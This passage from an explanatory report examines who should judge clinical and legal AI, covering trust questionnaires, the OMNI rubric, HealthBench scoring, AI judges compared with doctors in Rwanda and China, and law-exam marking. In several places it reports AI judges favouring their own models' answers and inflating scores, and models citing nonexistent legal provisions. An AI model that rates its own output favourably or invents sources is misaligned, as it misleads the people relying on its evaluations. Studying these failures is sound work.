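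The ratings correctly indicated that explanations helped, but they were misleading about which kind was better at exposing errors. People who saw either explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw a recommendation alone (3.56 against 3.17) and made more correct decisions (74 per cent against 68). Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, because the AI was usually right. The choice between them would matter more with an AI that made more mistakes, or where a single mistake could kill someone.

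The answers also depended on the task people had been doing. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict the AI's answer rather than make their own decision, and 62 per cent preferred the photos. Eight of 11 people who made their own decisions while thinking aloud preferred the photos too. To find out what doctors think of a system, it is therefore better to ask them after they have used it for their ordinary work than after a demonstration in which they had to study the explanations.

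These participants were members of the public judging food, but the same gap can appear with clinicians. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians gave an AI system an average trust score of 5.18 out of 7. They were significantly more confident in their decisions when they used it, but their diagnoses weren't significantly more accurate. The study could easily have missed a modest improvement with so few people, but a questionnaire that covered only trust and confidence would have made the system look like a clear success.

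Measures of trust are more useful when compared with correctness case by case. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) made this comparison for an agentic AI, one that can carry out several steps by itself. Physicians relied most on its output in 49 cases where it was wrong (23.9 per cent by the paper's count) and withheld their trust in 5 where it was right (4.6 per cent). Those 49 cases would have raised an ordinary trust score. Such errors were significantly less common than with a non-agentic version of the same model, which is a much more useful finding than higher trust. The paper defined trust strictly, though. Physicians ranked how far they relied on each output, and anything below first place counted as distrust.

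Ratings and performance don't always diverge. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved their decisions in 23 of 34 studies. This is decent evidence against the idea that people only like useless explanations. But these totals don't show that trust and decisions improved together in the same study, and some of the gains were small. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In another, it rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, but the doctors received the AI's help and its explanations together, so the explanations may have contributed little.

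Few researchers seem to report whether users' trust in an AI matched its ability. Only 11 of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* described clinicians whose trust was in line with the AI's competence, though the other studies may not have examined this. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) had already urged researchers to measure how well the person and the machine perform together, rather than either one alone. A questionnaire can then help explain the result, for example by showing that doctors ignored the explanations because they took too long to read.

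### OMNI, a form with ten headings

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) describes a rubric that clinicians fill in like a questionnaire to rate a single output rather than the model. They use a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" under each of ten headings: accuracy, safety, recognising uncertainty, completeness, clear communication, empathy, awareness of context, references, following instructions and avoiding coerciveness. Like the rubrics that physicians write for individual questions, OMNI covers only what a clinician can judge by reading the output.

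After a search found 69 relevant publications, three of the authors wrote a first draft with six broad headings and a sliding scale from −10 to +10. A panel of 23 people, including doctors, pharmacists, psychologists and administrators, revised it by email over three rounds. They split up the headings, replaced the scale with four ratings and no neutral option so that people had to take a side, and added "not applicable". The process ended when nobody raised a serious objection, although Cornelisse and colleagues admit that silence may not have meant agreement.

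An assessor starts at "strongly disagree" and moves up only if the output meets the conditions for the next rating, so the worst fault under a heading determines the score. In the blood-thinner case, the wrong dose would keep the accuracy score low no matter how clear the rest of the reply was.

Fifteen clinicians tried the form on 250 outputs: answers to health questions from Reddit, medical images and videos, answers to pharmacy teaching questions, and letters from oncologists to family doctors. Fifty of the Reddit answers came from users with a "Physician" tag, and all the other outputs came from AI. Three or four clinicians assessed each output, giving 9,600 ratings in total.

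Two assessors gave the same rating between 30.8 and 53.4 per cent of the time, depending on the task. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the four ratings into "agree" and "disagree", this rose to between 59.3 and 79.6 per cent. They infer that assessors often differed only in how strongly they felt. That is probably partly true, but merging ratings also produces more matches by chance. Two people who pick at random from four ratings match 25 per cent of the time, and with two ratings they match 50 per cent of the time. If both pick "agree" for 80 per cent of outputs, they match 68 per cent of the time by chance.

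They also report Gwet's AC2, a statistic similar to kappa but less affected when most ratings fall on one side, which ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. These figures look much better than the raw agreement of 30.8 to 53.4 per cent, partly because the version of AC2 they used gives credit for ratings that nearly match. The raw agreement is more useful to a clinic that wants to know whether assessors can tell a good reply from an excellent one.

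OMNI did find differences between some systems. GPT-5 received significantly more negative ratings for its references than Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both the Reddit and the pharmacy questions. But the pilot had no outside measure, such as errors planted in the outputs, so it can't show whether a high safety score means a reply is safe. Only three of the 15 assessors felt very confident that they knew what a good answer would look like before they scored one, and eight were "somewhat confident".

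The panel members and all 15 assessors were also investigators on the study. All 15 assessors said they would use or recommend the form again, but this is weak evidence because they had a stake in it. The obvious next test is to give OMNI to clinicians who had no part in making it, and to hide some dangerous errors among the outputs they assess.

### What a busy professional will complete

Cornelisse and colleagues didn't measure how long the form took. Each of the four doctors who scored the Reddit answers rated 150 answers under ten headings, for a total of 1,500 ratings. At 15 seconds a rating, that is more than six hours, not counting time spent reading the answers or writing comments. Co-authors may be willing to do this, but ward doctors almost certainly aren't.

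Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers to rank the things they want to measure, test the questionnaire before using it, and fit its length to the time people have. Twenty questions are too many for someone with five minutes. Researchers don't need to ask about anything a computer can record, such as how long a task took or whether the doctor changed a diagnosis.

Long forms can also tire respondents, who may then tick the same box all the way down. This makes the items look consistent, so it can raise alpha even though the answers are careless. Including a few statements with the opposite meaning helps to catch this. Buçinca and colleagues gave crowd workers check questions, such as what colour the sky is, and excluded 17 of 200 in one experiment and 11 of 113 in the other because of their answers. Doctors might find such a question insulting, but they may need similar checks because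 they get tired too.

A low response rate can mislead even if everyone who replies is careful. Suppose a hospital sends a form to 200 clinicians and 30 return it, with an average satisfaction of 4.2 out of 5. If the other 170 would have averaged 3.0, the average for all 200 is about 3.2. Payment can bring in more people, but not necessarily typical ones. Hou and Wang recruited clinicians through Upwork, a website for freelancers, at $15 to $25 an hour, and many senior doctors wouldn't work for that.

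Having a bilingual colleague translate the form isn't enough, because items that are distinct in English may not be in the other language. Spanish, for example, uses *confianza* for both trust and confidence, so respondents might not distinguish items about trusting the system from items about being confident in their own decision. The usual safeguard is to have a second translator put the form back into English and compare the result with the original. The clinic should then repeat the checks on the translated form, because a good alpha in English doesn't guarantee one in Spanish.

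Short, concrete questions are easier for everyone to answer. thenote.app's *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, a brief summary of research on AI health advice, reports that splitting broad questions into yes-or-no criteria cut rating time by more than half and produced better agreement than rating scales. For a working pharmacist, the form could be as short as "Would you give this reply to the patient as it stands?", with space for what she would change. She could complete it for five randomly chosen replies a week. If the researchers sometimes planted errors in a few of the five, her answers would also show how many she catches.

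## Who should judge clinical AI?

A pharmacist who checks five replies a week can monitor one clinic's system. But comparing thirty models takes thousands of judgements, and a new set is needed every time a model changes. One popular solution in medicine is for doctors to list what a good reply should contain and for an AI judge to check each reply against that list.

### Physicians write the criteria and a machine applies them

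The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. For this test, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a larger collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench. A language model had generated most of the conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points.

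Suppose a mother writes that her two-month-old son has a temperature of 38.6°C and asks what to give him. The model replies, "A fever at this age needs checking, so take him to a doctor today. You can give him a little ibuprofen while you wait." Suppose also that a physician has written four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get the baby seen urgently | +10 | Yes | 10 |
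| Asks whether he is feeding and breathing normally | +5 | No | 0 |
| Uses words a parent would understand | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests ibuprofen, which babies this young shouldn't have unless a doctor prescribes it | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply earns 5 points. HealthBench divides this by the 18 positive points available, which gives 28 per cent. If the AI judge had overlooked the ibuprofen, the score would have been 72 per cent.

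If the reply had also asked about feeding and breathing, it would have scored 56 per cent, which seems high for advice that includes a drug the baby shouldn't have. Under OMNI, the clinicians' form with ten headings, the ibuprofen alone would have kept the safety score low. A stricter physician could have set the penalty at −15, which would have reduced the same reply's score to 17 per cent. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose such weights without a transparent reason or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. It generates criteria from clinical guidelines instead, which works only where a guideline covers the case.

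GPT-4.1 does the marking, using the standard that physicians wrote. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marks with physicians' marks and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55 and 75 per cent of the time in both cases. GPT-4.1 is therefore a fair substitute for one physician, although one physician is not a very reliable judge.

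Newer AI judges do better. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, tested several of them on 997 criteria that physicians had marked. The best scored an F1 of about 0.85, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.80. Physicians scored 0.76 when compared with one another. Some of that gap may arise because the AI judges were compared with agreed marks, which are easier to match than one colleague's opinion.

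If AI judges can apply the criteria this well, it matters more whether the physicians wrote the right ones. HealthBench has become less useful for choosing between the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an outside comparison of medical AI, left HealthBench out because it didn't separate eight recent models well enough.

### The developer sets the exam

In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, together with a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians. Each of the test's 525 cases is a conversation between a clinician and a model, ending where the model has to reply. Physicians wrote the conversations, which cover paperwork, medical research and advice on patient care. Three or more physicians then settled the criteria for each case. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* describes this process as multi-stage adjudication.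 The scoring adjusts for length, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion.

Physicians wrote their own replies for comparison, with unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. They scored 43.7 and OpenAI's product scored 59.0, as Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports. OpenAI had deliberately made hard cases about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool, so neither score measures how often the product or the physicians get ordinary questions right.

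OpenAI published a very different figure at the same time: physicians rated 99.6 per cent of the product's responses safe and accurate in 6,924 conversations that clinicians had with it before the launch. The two figures are compatible because a reply can be safe and accurate and still leave out much of what a physician would want. About 28 responses in the trial were not rated safe and accurate. At that rate, a doctor who asked ten questions every working day would get one such response about every five weeks.

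OpenAI chose the cases, recruited the physicians who set the standard, and sells the product that beat the physicians. The result may still be true, but this setup gives the product an advantage even if nobody cheated. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that its network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and that their feedback both shapes ChatGPT's answers and becomes criteria for testing them. Its models have therefore been extensively tuned to give the kind of answer these physicians like. A physician writing a baseline reply hasn't had that feedback, and might leave out something that seems too obvious to tell a colleague.

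*InclusionMed* can help test for this advantage because it ran the same models on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional and on PhysicianBench, which other researchers made. Among the ten best models overall, an OpenAI model scored highest in nine of HealthBench Professional's 14 medical areas. On PhysicianBench, which tests models on tasks in patients' electronic records, OpenAI's two models completed 46 and 40 per cent of cases, while the three best models from Anthropic and Google completed 59 to 62 per cent.

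This pattern fits the idea that a company's models do best on its own test, but doesn't prove it. Answering a question and working through a patient's record are different skills, and OpenAI's models may simply be better at the first. *InclusionMed* has a potential conflict of interest too, because many of its contributors work for Ant Group, which has its own medical models.

A developer also chooses the AI judge. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, three models made the same blind comparisons of answers as medical specialists. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its ranking of the systems had a slight negative correlation with the specialists' ranking (−0.20). The correlation was higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.47) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.27). The models had no physician-written criteria, which probably made it easier for them to favour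 their own answers. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only two of 49 studies had tested whether an AI judge favoured its own output.

Changing the judge can also raise or lower all the scores. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians judging answers to one set of diagnostic cases gave an average score of 74 per cent. Gemini gave the same average, but GPT-5 gave 59 per cent and Claude 57. That 17-point spread is larger than the lead of about 15 points that OpenAI's product had over physicians on HealthBench Professional. The tests are different, but a judge from another company should check a lead of that size.

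OpenAI has also used human judges. It asked physicians to write replies to typical health questions, again without AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from its models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above the physicians'. OpenAI still ran the comparison, but no AI judge could bias it. Current models probably write better answers than unaided physicians, at least by the standards of the physicians OpenAI works with.

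### Which physicians?

Other physicians may have different standards. *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成* (2026), a July article in Beijing Daily (北京日报), described a study led by Beijing Friendship Hospital. More than 400 doctors graded five models' opinions on real cases from seven departments, including cardiology, ophthalmology and oncology, without knowing which model wrote which. Senior and junior doctors judged the models differently, as did doctors from different regions. An AI judge also graded the models and ranked a different one first than the doctors did.

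Li Jian, a radiologist on the team, blamed the AI judge's reliance on a standard answer. Faced with the same chest pain, a heart specialist looks first for coronary disease, a lung specialist thinks of a blood clot in the lung, and an emergency doctor immediately runs a heart trace to rule out a heart attack. Each response is reasonable in its own department. The explanation is plausible, but the newspaper gives no scores, so the differences between groups of doctors could be large or trivial.

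The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, mostly from 2024 and January 2025. The study's conclusion that AI can't yet replace doctors is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Its finding that the doctors disagreed with each other is less likely to go out of date.

Which doctor judges a clinical AI may matter more than whether that doctor is a specialist. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* compared a chatbot's answers about cardiac amyloidosis, an uncommon heart disease, with answers by cardiologists. Ten physicians from outside the specialty preferred the chatbot 81.1 per cent of the time, and three cardiologists preferred it 83.6 per cent of the time. But the rate for individual physicians among the ten ranged from 31.0 to 97.2 per cent. If the physician with the lowest rate had been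 the only judge, the cardiologists would have beaten the chatbot by more than two to one.

Yes-or-no criteria seem to reduce this problem. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that consistent differences between physicians account for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in HealthBench's yes-or-no marks. The chatbot study instead asked for an overall preference, which left each doctor free to decide what mattered.

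It makes sense to choose judges who know more than the people being judged, when such judges exist. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, subspecialists compared general cardiologists' assessments of 107 cases, made with and without a Google model called AMIE. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7 per cent of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7 per cent. A general cardiologist could have said whether AMIE was helpful, but might have missed the same things as the colleagues who wrote the assessments.

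Junior doctors are still useful judges of a system that junior doctors will use, because they can tell whether they follow its reasoning. They shouldn't make the final judgment on whether it is correct, because in the mammogram experiment wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most. The judge's region also matters, because clinics differ in the drugs and scans they can offer, and guidelines differ from place to place, as with Scotland's rule on switching blood thinners.

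### AI judges and local doctors in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could replace local doctors as judges of clinical answers in Rwanda. Community health workers submitted questions in Kinyarwanda like those they would ask a clinician, and five language models and some local clinicians answered them. Six other doctors, all general practitioners from one district hospital, then assessed 524 answers on eleven criteria, from agreement with medical consensus to potential for demographic bias.

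Two doctors separately scored each answer from 1 to 5. If their scores on any criterion were more than a point apart, they discussed it with a supervising doctor. Williams and colleagues dropped 18 answers on which the two doctors couldn't settle their differences. They gave five AI judges the same criteria and four examples of human scoring. They counted an AI judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion only if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

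| AI judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent to the doctors, out of 11 | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

A weighted jury of three of these judges reached five criteria. The researchers chose the weights to fit these same doctors' scores, so the jury would probably do slightly worse on new answers.

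Pairs of AI judges agreed with each other more (average kappa 0.53) than pairs of doctors did (0.32), and much more than AI judges agreed with doctors (0.22). Agreement among AI judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that judges from the same model family as the system they assess can share its blind spots and so inflate its score.

The AI judges did worst on demographic bias, which means treating people differently because of things like age, sex, ethnicity or income. The doctors saw some in the answers, but the AI judges gave almost every answer a perfect score. They did better at judging whether an answer suited local conditions, so a general lack of knowledge about Rwanda doesn't explain the failure. Williams and colleagues think a more detailed prompt, perhaps with worked examples, might help.

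These results look much worse than OpenAI's, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria that OpenAI checked. The form of the criteria probably explains part of the difference. "To what extent does the response avoid bias?" leaves the judge to work out what bias would look like in a given answer. "Does not assume that the family can pay for a private scan" is much easier to check, but someone who knows the families has to write it.

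The doctors were biased too. They were relatively generous to answers written by clinicians, more so than any AI judge was to answers from its own family of models. They still rated the models' answers higher overall. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, reports that the Rwandan ratings put the models 0.7 to 0.9 points ahead of the clinicians on the five-point scale. The doctors probably marked clinicians down less than the AI judges did. Most of the AI judges favored long answers much more than the doctors did.

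Assessing each answer cost $9.17 with a doctor and about 12 cents with the most expensive AI judge. All five AI judges date from 2025, and newer ones may match the doctors more often. Williams and colleagues admit that they had no independent definition of a correct answer, so the doctors weren't necessarily right when they disagreed with an AI judge. On demographic bias, though, people who treat the patients concerned are probably the best authority after the patients themselves.

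### Criteria for a single patient

HealthBench fits its criteria to conversations, while *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) fits them to real patients. The study took the records of 405 people with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose, and divided each person's care into up to six phases: initial tests, diagnosis, staging (working out how far the cancer has spread), treatment, side effects and follow-up. At each point, a model saw only what the doctors could have known at the time. The study included 941 such points and 17,688 criteria.

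The 30 models scored between 57 and 95 out of 100 for their decisions at diagnosis, but only between 9 and 56 at staging. A doctor who marked only the diagnoses would have approved of several models that did badly at staging, the next step.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes at different steps. At staging, they got 48.2 per cent of the decisions wrong and left out 3.1 per cent. During the initial tests, they got almost nothing wrong but left out 33.4 per cent, including checks for hepatitis B and baseline hearing tests. A specialist who reads a reply without a checklist will probably notice a wrong stage, but may overlook a missing hearing test because the reply contains no incorrect statement about it.

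Average safety scores also hid how often a model broke safety requirements, and a hospital would care more about that rate than about the average. In the treatment phase, Qwen3.6-27B had an average safety score of 95.1 but broke at least one safety requirement in 26.6 per cent of cases.

An AI judge also marked the replies here. To check it, three clinical experts independently marked 108 replies from three models and 12 cases. The AI judge gave the same mark as an expert 80.1 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 84.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say the first figure approaches the second, which is true of the totals.

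On three of the five kinds of criteria, such as the quality of decisions, the AI judge matched the experts almost exactly as often as they matched each other. Nearly all of the four-point gap must therefore come from the other two, safety and claims that the patient's record doesn't support, where a mistake could hurt someone. The AI judge's agreement with the experts looks strongest on these two, at 91 per cent for safety and 85 per cent for unsupported claims, but the experts appear to have agreed with each other even more often. If the checked replies had the same mix of criteria as the whole test, the experts agreed with each other on about 97 per cent of the two kinds combined, against about 89 per cent for the AI judge. That would mean the AI judge disagreed with an expert nearly four times as often as another expert did.

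So if experts can check only some of an AI judge's marks, they should start with safety. They are least useful for judging whether the evidence was strong enough to support a conclusion about the patient's condition, where they agreed with each other only 69 per cent of the time. However, these figures come from only twelve cases, and a different twelve could have changed them.

### Nurses, pharmacists and patients

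Almost all the judges so far have been physicians. Pharmacists, physician assistants and nurses with advanced qualifications can also use ChatGPT for Clinicians, but physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench Professional and provided the human baseline. Very few studies seem to have had nurses or pharmacists grade the same answers as physicians, so the case for including them as judges is based mainly on what they learn from their work.

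In the case of the feverish baby, a pharmacist is the obvious person to spot the problem with the ibuprofen. A children's nurse who answers calls from parents might notice that the reply doesn't say what to do if the surgery has no appointments today. The mother can say what she understood by "take him to a doctor today", which could mean the emergency department now or the family doctor after work. A physician might well write criteria for all of these, but would be guessing how the mother understood the advice.

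Patients are the least represented group. *InclusionMed* sorts tests of medical AI by whether they cover the needs of patients and the public, health professionals, or administrators. None of the five tests it selected from 388 candidates mainly covers patients. Some of the tests it tried and dropped were no longer useful because models scored too highly on them.

In HealthBench Professional, all ten leading models scored higher on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions. Physicians wrote the criteria for good communication, so the scores show that the models write what physicians think patients need to read, which may not be what patients find helpful.

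It would be sensible to divide the criteria among several groups rather than pick one profession. Pharmacists could write and check the criteria about drugs, and nurses those about care at home or on the ward. Patients could read the AI's replies and say what they would do next. A physician would still have to resolve conflicts between these groups, such as when the pharmacist wants four warnings but the patient stops reading after two.

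### Better answers and healthier patients

Even a panel like this would judge only the answers, and a good answer helps a patient only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. Physicians' satisfaction isn't a safe guide to whether an answer is good. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians put real clinical dilemmas to three models, and their satisfaction with the replies didn't reflect how accurate or relevant the cited research was.

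Longer answers can get higher ratings but be less useful to doctors. *评测成绩亮眼，为何医疗大模型还走不进医院* (林, 2026) examines why medical models with high test scores rarely reach hospital wards. Chen Xiuyuan, a chest surgeon in Beijing, told the reporter that a doctor has the energy to read four or five hundred Chinese characters of advice but not several thousand. A judge with a checklist and plenty of time may give the longer answer more points.

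Researchers can get evidence closer to patient care by measuring what clinicians do. According to the Kenyan study, randomised trials in routine care have begun to show that clinicians make better decisions when a language model is built into their work. These trials provide much stronger evidence than ratings because they include clinicians who ignore or misread the model's advice.

Better decisions still may not make patients healthier. Chen also mentioned a recent study in Uganda, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which patients did no better when an AI system worked fully automatically. He said it was hard to tell whether the model or its users were at fault. Ratings of the system's answers couldn't have settled that, and they could have made the system look successful.

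Trials that measure patients' health are rare partly because they have to be big. Suppose 4 per cent of a clinic's patients are hospitalised within a month, and a good AI system would cut this to 3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 5,300 patients with the system and another 5,300 without it. By the time they finished, the developer would probably have replaced the model, and someone would have to judge whether the new one's answers were at least as good.

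## Who should judge legal AI?

Legal AI has no outcome measure as good as hospital admissions in a medical trial, because winning or losing a case doesn't reliably show whether the advice was sound. Most evaluations therefore rely on someone's opinion of the answer, and good lawyers can disagree about how good it is.

Suppose an aunt worries that her nephew's part-time job leaves him too little time to study. She promises to pay him what he earns there if he quits, and he does. US courts usually enforce a promise only if the other person gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. One lawyer might argue that the aunt got what she asked for, so the promise binds her. Another might say that she offered a gift, and that quitting was just a condition for receiving it. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used this question in a test of AI tutors, reported in *Law Professors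 Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. The professor who wrote the question had labelled it as one the legal standard doesn't clearly settle, so both lawyers could deserve full marks.

German law has no requirement of consideration, but it does require a notary for most promises of gifts. An answer about a promised gift that earns top marks in Chicago could therefore be wrong in Berlin, so whoever marks it has to know which law applies.

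### Citations and arguments

Legal answers also cite statutes and cases, and checking a citation takes different skills from judging an argument. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners found a citation to a nonexistent provision, Article 514(4) of the Public Procurement Law. Anyone with a copy of the law could have caught that error, and so could a simple computer program.

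Article 107(3) does exist, but the models misapplied it, which is much harder to catch than a citation to an article that doesn't exist. In the exam case, a public buyer had rejected a bid because one of its documents was incomplete. Article 107(3) stops bidders from adding to certain documents later, but the incomplete document wasn't one of them, so the buyer should have asked for the missing pages under Article 107(2). A program that checked only whether the article existed would have accepted the citation. Only someone who understands both the law and the dispute would see the mistake.

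An intermediate check is whether a real source says what the answer claims. A law student can often do this by reading the source. The check is useful even when an AI system looks up its sources. Karp and colleagues cite a 2024 study of commercial legal research tools that found made-up or unsupported material in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. It makes sense to check the citations first, so that lawyers don't spend an hour on an argument that rests on an invented case, though accurate citations don't show that the argument is sound.

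### What the law professors judged

Salinas and colleagues invited all 60 professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular textbook, and 16, from 14 US law schools, took part. The professors wrote the kind of questions first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, ten each on specific cases or statutes, general doctrines, hypothetical disputes and policy. In one hypothetical, a man offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke!" through a megaphone when the swimmers are halfway there.

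Each professor answered ten questions written by other professors. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM could consult the textbook. Both systems had instructions to answer like a professor in office hours and to aim for about 90 words, the average length of the professors' sample answers.

The professors then judged pairs of anonymous answers, shown side by side. For each pair, they chose the answer they would rather give to a student; ties were not allowed. They could also flag either answer as harmful to learning. They made 2,918 comparisons, apparently including some between the two AI systems.

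| | AI systems | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human–AI comparisons won | about 75% | about 25% |
| Average rate of harm flags | 3.5% | 12.1% |

All 16 professors chose the AI's answers more often than their colleagues' answers, and the lowest rate was 56 per cent. As writers, the best professor won 51 per cent of comparisons with the AI systems and the worst won 3 per cent. Harm rates for individual professors ranged from 1 to nearly 40 per cent, so a few professors account for much of the 12 per cent average.

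The harm rate is the average share of judges who flagged an answer. For the AI systems, about one judge in 28 flagged each answer on average. This average can't show whether many answers were each flagged by one professor or a few were flagged by all of them, and a law school would want to know which.

The AI systems were competing with professors who had to answer quickly. The instructions allowed about three minutes per answer, discouraged research, and had earlier told the professors to imagine a long line of students and a faculty meeting to get to. The comparison is fair for office hours, where students do get rushed answers, but it doesn't show that Gemini knows more contract law than a professor who has an afternoon to answer.

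The study also tested contested law less than its framing suggests. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* quotes Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, as saying that in law there often isn't a right answer. But the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, and only three as lacking a clear rule or precedent. The AI systems did about as well on hypotheticals as on questions about particular cases and statutes, which is some evidence that they can do more than recall textbook material.

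Longer answers tended to win, as they do when doctors or AI models are the judges. But the AI systems won more often than the researchers predicted from length, readability and other features of style, so content probably mattered too, although these measures of style were crude.

The judges were apparently co-authors of the paper, since its authors include 16 professors from 14 law schools other than Stanford, which matches the number of participants and schools. They didn't know who had written which answer, and they had no obvious reason to want their own answers to lose. Still, it would be good to repeat the comparison with professors who have no part in the research. The 16 also came disproportionately from the most prestigious law schools.

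Nobody in this study judged client advice, contracts or court filings. A student's question comes with all the relevant facts, and a wrong answer can be corrected in the next class. The researchers also did not measure whether students learned anything. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, said the researchers were "not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors".

Several earlier studies concluded that AI wasn't ready to advise students. Salinas and colleagues think their results differ partly because those studies marked answers as right or wrong, while theirs compared pairs of answers to see which was better. They also tested newer models that reason before answering. Both sets of results could be correct, because an AI answer can be better than a rushed professor's and still leave out something the student needs.

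### Did the professors share a standard?

The paper argues that the professors were applying a common professional standard rather than personal taste. As evidence, it reports how often two judges agreed when they saw the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a professor. They chose the same answer about 77 per cent of the time on policy questions, 68 per cent on cases and statutes, and 65 per cent on doctrines and hypotheticals.

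These figures all exceed a minimum that the researchers calculated, which is the lowest agreement arithmetically possible given how often the judges chose Gemini. That minimum is too easy to beat, because judges who picked at random would usually exceed it. If two professors each chose Gemini 76 per cent of the time without reading anything, they would agree on about 64 per cent of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²).

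Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.35 to 0.40 for policy questions and about 0.1 or less for the other three kinds. So the professors agreed that the AI's answers were usually better, but agreed little on which pairs were the exceptions. Oddly, they agreed most on policy, where the answers are supposed to be least settled.

Another analysis in the paper is better evidence that the judges shared a standard. Judges were more likely to choose a professor's answer over the AI's when the other judges rated that professor highly. They must have valued some of the same qualities, even if they often disagreed about particular pairs of answers.

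### The Polish examination

The Polish examiners instead marked rulings on invented disputes. Candidates get two hours to write a ruling, and they need at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors to pass. The AI systems could search statutes and past rulings, which human candidates can't do. After the official committee had marked the AI systems' rulings, Karp and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark them too, using the official criteria and a list of the correct conclusions.

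| Model | Examining committee | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three rulings, while GPT-4o would have passed them comfortably. GPT-4o also rated Bielik's ruling, which the committee thought deserved disqualification, almost the same as the other two.

Nearly all of the 51-point gap for GPT-4.1 came from two criteria, the use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts. The committee gave every model 0 out of 30 for legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave every model 28. Their marks for language and style differed by only one point for both GPT-4.1 and Claude.

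The committee's comments explain the low marks. GPT-4.1 cited past rulings that had little relevance to the case and, in the committee's view, invented a problem that wasn't in the facts. It also named a panel of several members when the case required a single member. Claude reached a largely correct result but supported it with contradictory reasoning and misapplied provisions. Bielik dated its ruling before the appeal and referred to claims that nobody had made.

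GPT-4o did notice one of the most important mistakes. Its comments on Bielik's ruling mention that the model relied on Article 107(3) when it should have considered Article 107(2), and the whole dispute depended on this point. But GPT-4o called the mistake a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two points. The list of correct conclusions helped it find the error but not recognize how serious it was. A better rubric could specify how serious such errors are, for example by capping the score of any ruling that applies the wrong paragraph. The AI judge's instructions also didn't include the text of the law, so it couldn't look up whether Article 514(4) existed.

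Even the committee initially thought the rulings looked legally valid. One comment on GPT-4.1's ruling was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This is a reason to be careful about quick judgements in law. The organisers of the professors' study expected each comparison to take about 45 seconds, which may be enough for two 90-word answers on a subject the judge has taught for years. But Claude's ruling was more than 3,500 words long, and its worst faults were in how the parts fitted together.

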